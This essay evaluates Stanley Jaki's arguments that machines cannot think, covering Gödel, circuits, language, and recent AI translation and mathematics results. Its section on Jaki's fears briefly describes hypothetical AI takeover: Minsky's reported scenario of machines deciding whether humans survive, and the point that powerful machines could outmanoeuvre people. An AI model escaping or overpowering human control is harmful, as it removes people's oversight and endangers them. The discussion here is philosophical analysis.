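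In the third chapter, on psychology, Jaki traced the hope for a physics of the mind from John Locke's early admirers to Sigmund Freud, who in 1895 drew up a plan to reduce psychology to physics and gave it up within a year. By the twentieth century the rival schools could not agree on a method. Freud's followers relied on introspection, while the behaviourists ruled it out and studied only outward behaviour.

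*Jaki's Comments on Human Consciousness and Computers* (2012), a blogger's summary of the book, gives a good example of the older ambition. The eighteenth-century physician David Hartley proposed the formula W = F²/L, where W is a person's love of the world, F the fear of God and L the love of God. According to the blogger, Jaki rearranged this as L = W × F² and found a contradiction. Either Jaki or the blogger made a mistake, because the correct rearrangement is L = F²/W. This matches what Hartley intended, that for a given amount of fear, the more a person loves the world, the less they love God. The formula fails because nobody can measure any of the three quantities.

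Jaki concluded that psychology is not a science in the sense that physics is. Most psychologists would agree, but his conclusion does not count against physicalism, because a thing can consist entirely of matter and still be too complicated for the methods of physics. Biologists, for example, cannot reduce bird migration to a few equations, but they do not suppose that a bird contains something immaterial.

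In his last chapter, on language, Jaki argued that words, unlike the parts of a machine, do not have exact boundaries. One of his two examples was Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tried in his youth to analyse all meaningful statements into simple elements and later abandoned the attempt. Wittgenstein observed that chess, football and patience are all games, although no single feature makes them so. The other example was machine translation, which funders had largely given up on by 1972 after two decades and millions of dollars, though it later succeeded.

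Jaki was right that words are inexact, but a machine with exact parts can still represent something inexact. A newspaper photograph of fog is made of dots that are either there or not, yet the fog in it has no sharp edge. Similarly, a programmer can store how often people call different activities "games" without strictly defining the word. Jaki's point does count against programs that give every word a fixed meaning, as many early ones did.

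### Gödel's theorems applied to machines

So far Jaki had argued that nobody had yet explained the mind in terms of quantities. He then turned to what he called the dualist's "most effective weapon", Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He thought they defeated the physicalist even in arithmetic, where machines seem strongest. In the 1972 article his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Proofs about quantities rest on our ability to do arithmetic consistently, and therefore on a set of arithmetical laws.
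2. This set must have a proof of its consistency. Otherwise two and two will not "always and necessarily" make four.
3. Gödel showed that no sufficiently broad set of such laws contains its own proof of consistency.
4. Anyone who wants the proof must therefore bring in assumptions from outside the set, and those assumptions need a proof in their turn.
5. This reasoning from outside is metamathematical. By definition it has no quantitative symbols that engineers could build into a computer as parts, so the explanation of man as a machine breaks down.

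The second step is doubtful, because arithmetic can be consistent without a proof. The fifth is mistaken, because Gödel had used code numbers to express metamathematics in the kind of symbols that Jaki said could not express it.

The standard axioms for the whole numbers, which mathematicians call Peano arithmetic, provide an example. If they are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from those axioms alone. But the proof is easy in set theory, a stronger system in which a mathematician can construct the collection of whole numbers and show that every Peano axiom is true of it. The rules of inference lead only from true statements to true statements, and "0 = 1" is false, so no proof from the axioms can end in "0 = 1", which means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Written out in full, this proof is a finite list of formulas that follow from the axioms of set theory by explicit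 rules, so a computer can check every line. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem.

Jaki could answer that set theory cannot prove its own consistency either. This is true, but mathematicians, like the machine, eventually have to rely on axioms whose consistency they have not proved. He believed that the mind grasps reality directly and does not depend on axioms for all its certainty, which may be so but doesn't follow from Gödel's theorems.

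The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a better-known argument in 1961. He argued that for any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true. He concluded that no machine is equivalent to a mind. The usual objection is that we know the sentence is true only if we know the machine is consistent, and we may have no way to find that out for a complicated machine.

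The 2012 blog post attributes Lucas's argument to Jaki's book as well. Jaki had come close to it in 1966, in a passage from *The Relevance of Physics* that Nickel reprints in *Erudite Musings from the Pen of Stanley L. Jaki*. He wrote that Gödel's theorem casts light on "the immense superiority of the human brain" over computers, none of which could produce anything comparable to the theorem. By 1972 he rejected this way of arguing. He thought it conceded too much, because saying that a mind can do one thing more than a machine implies that the machine can do the rest, such as adding, multiplying and proving theorems in geometry. Jaki called this "the worst fallacy of the whole modern discussion". His own argument from Gödel, a few lines earlier, is open to a similar complaint, since it too singles out one kind of reasoning as something machines cannot do.

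Gödel was more cautious than either of them. In a 1951 lecture he accepted that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. Jaki later criticized him for conceding even this possibility.

### Raindrops in a gutter

Jaki argued that machines do not even add. A gutter collects millions of raindrops, he wrote, and nobody says that it adds them. A computer collects electrical impulses and sends them along fixed routes, and "in the process no addition is performed". He thought only a mind could find meaning in the steps.

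An adding circuit illustrates his point. High and low voltages represent the binary digits 1 and 0. If both inputs are high, the transistors make the units output low and the carry output high. We read this as 1 + 1 = 10, where 10 is binary for two. The voltages would be the same even if nobody had ever thought of using them for numbers.

Jaki was right that the digits on a pocket calculator stand for dollars or sheep only because people use them that way. But the gutter is a poor comparison, because engineers design an adding circuit so that its output matches the correct sum for every pair of inputs, and they can tell when it is broken.

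The more serious objection is that Jaki's description also fits the brain. A neuron takes in charged atoms through its membrane and fires when the voltage across it passes a threshold, and no single neuron understands numbers. If impulses that follow physical laws can never amount to addition, then brains cannot add either. Jaki would have agreed, because he thought the mind does the adding. But a physicalist thinks people add through billions of neurons working together, and will ask why enough circuits could not do the same. Jaki could answer only by assuming that the mind is more than the brain, which was the point in dispute.

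He seems to have realized that arguments about circuits would not be enough. He wrote that the ultimate proof has little to do with computer science and depends on appreciating experiences so ordinary that we overlook them. His favourite example came from the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Arthur Compton. In a lecture at Yale, Compton bent his little finger and said that if the laws of physics contradicted his conviction that he could move it at will, physicists would have to revise them.

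Few people would give up that conviction for a theory. But a physicalist can agree that Compton moved his finger because he decided to, and still hold that the decision was an event in his brain. Compton could not tell from the experience of deciding whether his decision had physical causes.

In *Means to Message* (1999), which Reedings quotes, Jaki used another argument, which he credited to "an unabashed materialist" writing in 1927. This was the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane reasoned that if atoms in his brain determined all his thoughts, his beliefs might be chemically sound, but he would have no reason to think them true. He withdrew the argument in 1954, because computers had convinced him that a physical process can also follow the laws of logic. Jaki could have replied that a computer follows them only as its builders interpret it, but that reply would depend on the gutter example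 again.

### Soul and body

When Jaki's summary appeared in the journal of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in science, the Stanford materials scientist Richard Bube added a comment. He thought that Jaki had written as if Christians had to choose between strict dualism and materialism, and he set out four models:

| Model | Soul and body | At death |
|---|---|---|
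| Strict dualism | The soul is the true person and controls an independent body | The soul lives on without the body |
| Piano player | The person is like music, which needs both the player (soul) and the piano (body) | The soul remains, but the person is incomplete until the resurrection |
| Emergence | The soul is real, and arises when the parts of a living human being interact in the right pattern | God keeps the person's identity in mind and raises the person to new life |
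| Materialistic exclusionism | There is no soul, only physics and chemistry | The person dies completely |

Bube preferred emergence. He compared it to the way life arises from parts that are not themselves alive.

In *No Other Options*, Jaki (1972) replied that only two of the four models were really distinct. He dismissed the piano-player model as René Descartes's mechanical distortion of strict dualism. Against emergence, he argued that if the "I" is a product of biochemical structure, it must cease to exist when that structure breaks down. God could then keep it in mind only as a possibility, whereas Christ spoke of the God of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob as a God of the living. Jaki added that Herbert Feigl, a philosopher who rejected the soul altogether, had once told him that he saw no difference between himself and Christians who gave up strict dualism.

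Jaki's reply does not show that emergence is the same as materialistic exclusionism. Bube held that people have real souls while they are alive, which the exclusionist denies. The passage about Abraham does not settle the matter either, since in the Gospels Jesus uses it to defend the resurrection, which Bube also believed in. But Jaki did find a real difficulty. If nothing of a person survives death except God's knowledge of them, it is hard to say why the person God raises is the same person and not a perfect copy.

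Jaki accepted the label of strict dualism in this exchange, but in the 1988 lecture he distinguished his dualism from Descartes's, in which, as he put it, the mind is merely attached to the body. Jaki held that the two are closely united and that the mind works "in the utmost dependence on the body". This view follows Aquinas, who taught that the soul is what makes a body a living human being.

A dualist of this kind can accept that a blow to the head disturbs thought and that every act of thinking has its counterpart in the brain, so progress in brain research would not by itself refute Jaki. But by uniting soul and body so closely, he made it harder to explain how the soul could think without a body after death. Aquinas had seen this problem and answered that God gives the separated soul another way of knowing.

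## How did he answer the artificial intelligence of the 1980s, and how do his claims stand now?

When Jaki wrote his 1969 book, artificial intelligence was still a subject for specialists. By the late 1980s large bookshops had a section for it, and he disliked most of what he found there. He responded in "Language, Logic, Logos", a lecture he gave in April 1988 at a symposium in Lexington, Kentucky. There he relied mainly on an argument about words, whereas his 1972 summary of the book had relied on Gödel's theorems and on what happens inside a circuit.

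### Why a machine cannot know one word

Jaki's premise is that every noun, verb and adjective is general. "Bench" applies to every bench, including those nobody has built yet, but the senses present only particular benches. Jaki concluded that something beyond the senses must recognize what all benches have in common. Like Aristotle and Aquinas, he took this to be the intellect, whose acts he thought go beyond the limits of matter. A machine consists of what he called "truly singular items", each in one state at any given moment. He inferred that it cannot grasp anything general, and so cannot know even a single word.

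Jaki thought critics of artificial intelligence had to deny that a computer understands even one word. If it understood one word, nobody could explain why it should not learn all the others and the rules for combining them. If it understood what it is to act for a purpose, it might well have purposes of its own.

The argument proves less than Jaki needed, because a particular material thing can respond to a general property. A sieve is made of particular wires, yet it would hold back any pebble above a certain size. Jaki would rightly answer that a sieve does not know what size is. But he needed to show that it lacks this understanding because it is a particular material thing, and being one does not stop it from sorting pebbles by a general rule.

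The claim that one word leads to all the others assumes that understanding is all or nothing. A border collie named Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys but never learned to converse. Jaki would have denied that she knew any of the names. Someone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees can say that she understood a little, and can say the same of a machine without granting it full understanding.

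### "Bit" and "now"

Jaki expected computers to do very well wherever a symbol's form carries almost all of its meaning, as in mathematics. He thought formalization, or putting knowledge into fixed symbols and rules, would be much harder with everyday words. His best example was "bit", which can mean the mouthpiece of a bridle, a short time, twelve and a half cents, the cutting edge of a hatchet, the end of a key, a part in a play or a unit of information, while B.I.T. is a degree in industrial technology. According to Jaki, these meanings have nothing in common. A programmer would have to formalize each one separately and then get the machine to choose the right one from the context.

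He exaggerated a little, since the "bit" of a bridle and the "bit" of a hatchet both come from biting, and "a bit" in the sense of a short time comes from a piece bitten off. But the problem was real, and many programs of his day could not solve it.

Jaki then asked why definitions work. Dictionaries explain each imprecise word with other imprecise words. If thinking were only reckoning with words, as Thomas Hobbes believed, every definition should add to the vagueness. Definitions usually make things clearer, so Jaki concluded that the mind must reach past the words to the thing itself. But vague clues can combine to give a precise result, and a machine can combine them too. "Striped", "African" and "like a horse" each fit many animals, but together they fit little besides the zebra.

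He also thought that no one could formalize "now". He argued that if one electrical impulse can stand for it, any other impulse could do so equally well. But "now" refers to the time at which someone says it, and a program can follow that rule by reading its clock. The rule does leave out the experience of the present, which may have been Jaki's real concern, since he cited Einstein's remark that the now lies outside physics.

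### Advice to critics

Jaki described these difficulties at length, but in the first of ten guidelines he told critics not to rest their case on them. He predicted that formalization would advance "by leaps and bounds". He compared critics who rely on the failures of programs to theologians who had used gaps in science as evidence for God, and who lost that evidence when scientists filled the gaps.

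The second guideline was to concede nothing on understanding. Jaki considered understanding a "primary datum", something we cannot explain in terms of anything simpler. He held that people must understand a thing before they can formalize it.

Much of the remaining advice is about debate. Jaki recommended quoting blunt admissions by computer experts, such as Herbert Grosch, who told a 1984 conference that the emperor of artificial intelligence was naked from the ankles up. Grosch granted the emperor sturdy shoes, meaning expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Jaki conceded that such quotations work mainly as psychology. They also go out of date, a danger his first guideline warned about. He also advised holding on to moderate realism and remembering that a sound proof may not convince an opponent who denies that the mind knows real things. His last guideline was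 to recognize how much belief in human dignity owes to Christianity. Jaki thought that words keep their full worth only where people believe in Christ as the Logos, or Word of God, which explains the lecture's title.

His second guideline set him against the best-known critics of artificial intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that people cope with the world through bodily skills they could never turn into rules. Jaki agreed that thinking depends on the body in countless ways, but he accused Dreyfus of "covert materialism" for treating understanding itself as a bodily process. If Dreyfus was right, a machine with a sufficiently human body might understand, whereas Jaki thought no body would be enough to give a machine understanding.

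Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when people confided in it. He argued that computers might become intelligent, but that their intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. Jaki thought Weizenbaum had conceded the main point by granting machines ordinary knowledge and denying them only wisdom.

Karl Popper called computers "glorified pencils", but he advised against taking up Turing's challenge to specify exactly a human ability that no machine could have. He appealed to subjective experience instead. Jaki replied that once people describe an experience, programmers have something to formalize, and that Popper needed a real mind or soul that has the experience. This criticism is harsh, because Popper had defended the mind's power to act on the brain in a book he wrote with John Eccles, although he did reject the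 idea that the soul is a substance.

Gödel conceded that a machine might match human mathematical intuition. Jaki thought Gödel had gone wrong by looking for certainty in mathematics, because people are certain of the ordinary things around them before they do any mathematics.

Jaki's position is safer than Dreyfus's or Weizenbaum's because no new program can refute it, but for the same reason, a program's failure can't support it.

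### Hofstadter's dismissal

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, defended the idea that minds could arise from formal rules. In its annotated bibliography, Hofstadter wrote that every page of Jaki's *Brain, Mind and Computers* "exudes contempt" for the computational approach to the mind, though he found its points interesting to ponder. Jaki complained that Hofstadter had then pondered none of them and had not even mentioned the book's four main themes, which Jaki had listed in the preface of the edition Hofstadter cited.

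The complaint is fair, though a bibliography entry leaves little room for a reply. Jaki also tried to show that Hofstadter contradicted himself. Hofstadter had urged his readers to confront and savour the apparent gulf between the formal and the informal, and Jaki called this a most non-mechanical thing to ask of a machine. The request contradicts Hofstadter's position only if savouring an idea is not a mechanical process, which Hofstadter disputed.

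### What Jaki feared

Jaki put the chances of intelligent machines at "absolutely nil", so he wrote about controlling them only hypothetically. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself to genius level in months, and people would survive only if the machines allowed it, perhaps as pets. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

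Jaki mocked the timetable but accepted the reasoning. If machines ever achieved what Minsky called "immense mentalities", he wrote, human minds could hardly keep them under control. He added that, on their advocates' Darwinian assumptions, such machines would inevitably face a life-and-death struggle with one another and with humans. He also recalled a conversation about the Manchester computer in which Turing supposed that people would eventually not know how the machine did what it did. Jaki thought nothing could be more frightening than an all-knowing being that was a complete mystery.

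Jaki tied the risk of losing control of machines too closely to whether they understand anything. A chess program can beat the world champion without, in his view, understanding a single move. A machine that understood nothing in his sense might also outmanoeuvre people in other matters, so even if his argument against intelligent machines were sound, it would not show that powerful machines are safe.

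The dangers Jaki took seriously came from people. He thought that belief in thinking machines damages the intellect, and that this may be the greatest of all harms, although no authority could act against it as the US Food and Drug Administration had acted against false claims for face creams. He also feared for morals, arguing that if only measurable patterns count as knowledge, people will come to accept any behaviour that is common enough. He offered little evidence that artificial intelligence was causing this, and many of its critics and supporters have held firm moral views. Finally, he held that machines cannot sin but people can abuse them, and recent history made him expect that they would abuse computers too.

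### Translation and ambiguous words

Some of Jaki's claims about language were predictions that later results can test. He thought early work on machine translation had gone wrong because its designers believed that language can be divided into separate units. Machine translation has since become so good that researchers struggle to find hard enough tests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems and chose more difficult texts for this reason.

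Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked contributors to *Last Translation Benchmark* for examples that leading systems get wrong, and collected 3,456 in 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although holders of a men's record must be men. Contributors selected the examples for their difficulty, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

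Translation models also still make mistakes with ordinary texts. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team examined 5,000 everyday translations by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. The new model reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. Technical vocabulary is another weak point. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts marked three commercial models' translations of Galen, a second-century Greek physician. When a single critical error failed a passage, 87% of the passages from an explanatory work passed, but only 43% of those from a work on drugs that had no earlier translation.

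Jaki's expectation about ambiguous words has held up less well. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models words in context and asked them to choose the right dictionary sense from a list. The best model was right 95.6% of the time. On the hardest cases, it did worse than expert lexicographers when the senses were finely divided, but about as well when the researchers merged similar senses. The list makes the task easier than open conversation, but choosing among the senses of a word like "bit" is the task Jaki thought would make programmers despair.

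The models succeed because nobody has to formalize each sense by hand. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the surrounding words. "Bit" starts with the same numbers everywhere, but they change differently after "the rider adjusted the horse's" than after "the computer stores each". Jaki thought that meanings with flexible boundaries would never fit into "the cubbyholes of binary algebra". He was right that the boundaries are flexible, since the three lexicographers in the study often disagreed about the hardest cases, but the models' lists of numbers don't have sharp boundaries either.

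Jaki also doubted that machines could handle small words such as "if", "but" and "as", which can express many different relations. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of seven models on two comparable words, "may" and "must". "You may leave" usually gives permission, while "it may rain" states a possibility. The larger models separated such senses much better when they had more context. Small models trained on limited text did not learn the distinction reliably.

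Jaki's first guideline allowed for such progress, but the progress refutes his hints elsewhere in the lecture that programmers would be unable to make machines handle ordinary language.

### Can a computer discover anything?

Jaki wrote that a computer discovers no more than a slide rule or an abacus does. He was thinking partly of BACON, a program that had recovered Ohm's law of electricity and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data. He objected that anyone who follows its steps can see the result was inevitable. This was a reasonable criticism of BACON, whose designers already knew the laws and gave it suitable data.

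This claim does not fit recent mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) described this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant field. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which you assign one of several colours to each point in a network. Every link has a rule that fixes the colour of one end once you have chosen the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by choosing one colour and following the links. Quanta Magazine's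 *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is roughly that when even the best colouring breaks a few rules, it can be extremely hard to find even a poor approximation to it.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written but said it contained "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that researchers in the field had been using.

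The maker of a slide rule has to know about logarithms to mark the scales, but nobody at OpenAI knew this proof before the model produced it. Jaki could still say that the result followed inevitably from the program and its training, but every theorem follows inevitably from its axioms, and mathematicians still discover theorems. If discovering something means finding out what nobody knew, Jaki's claim is false. He could save it by adding that a discoverer must understand what it has found, but that would make it a claim about understanding, which the proof alone can't settle.

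### Do the models understand?

The Unique Games proof gives some support to each side. When Aaronson wrote, the proof checker Lean had certified it, but apparently no human had understood it yet. Jaki always said that formal correctness was possible without understanding. But Moshkovitz could not follow the paper without help, and asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve. It gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from across the paper. Teachers usually take that ability in a student as a sign of understanding.

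A better argument for the models comes from research on what happens inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that largely the same internal patterns represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. When they replaced the pattern for "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argued in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such findings reveal a form of understanding, that of connecting the many ways a thing can appear, though it remains very different from ours.

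This evidence bears directly on Jaki's argument about words. The pattern for smallness is a state of a particular machine, yet the model uses it for small things in general and in several languages. Jaki would have replied that the pattern is one more formalization, which someone still has to understand. But that reply has the same problem as his example of raindrops in a gutter, because it applies equally well to patterns of activity in the brain.

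*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) makes a case against language models that does not depend on the soul. It starts from the fact that a model trained on text learns only which words tend to occur together. Suppose "mip" means left and "mop" means right on one island, while on another the meanings are reversed and everything else is a mirror image of the first. People on both islands could write exactly the same books. A model trained on those books could predict every sentence and still have no way to tell which direction "mip" refers to. The paper concludes that the words such a model learns are completely detached from their meanings.

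This is a serious objection to the idea that patterns of words are enough to determine what the words refer to. It is less convincing as an account of actual models. The books on the first island came from people who used "mip" for left, and a word can keep its reference when someone learns it from others. Most of us learned the name "Kepler" from books and still use it to refer to Kepler. Leading models also learn from pictures, which tie at least some words to how things look. The argument also does not support Jaki's broader claim, because it leaves open whether a robot could learn what "left" means by turning left.

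The evidence therefore suggests that the models have some understanding in the everyday sense, in which people show that they understand a word by using it correctly, explaining it and drawing conclusions from it. The mistake about the nurses shows that this ability is uneven. The evidence can't show whether the models also perform the inner act Jaki described, because he defined it so that no performance could reveal it. He could reply that we don't judge other people by performance alone, since we know they are beings like ourselves. That is a good reason to be more confident about people than about machines, but it doesn't show that machines have no understanding.

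In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that reaches a similar conclusion to Jaki's. It says that artificial intelligence can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. Like Jaki, it draws on Aquinas and insists that people remain responsible for what they do with machines. But it gives much more weight than he did to the way human intelligence grows through the body, relationships and experience. In that respect it is closer to Dreyfus, although unlike him it also affirms a spiritual soul.
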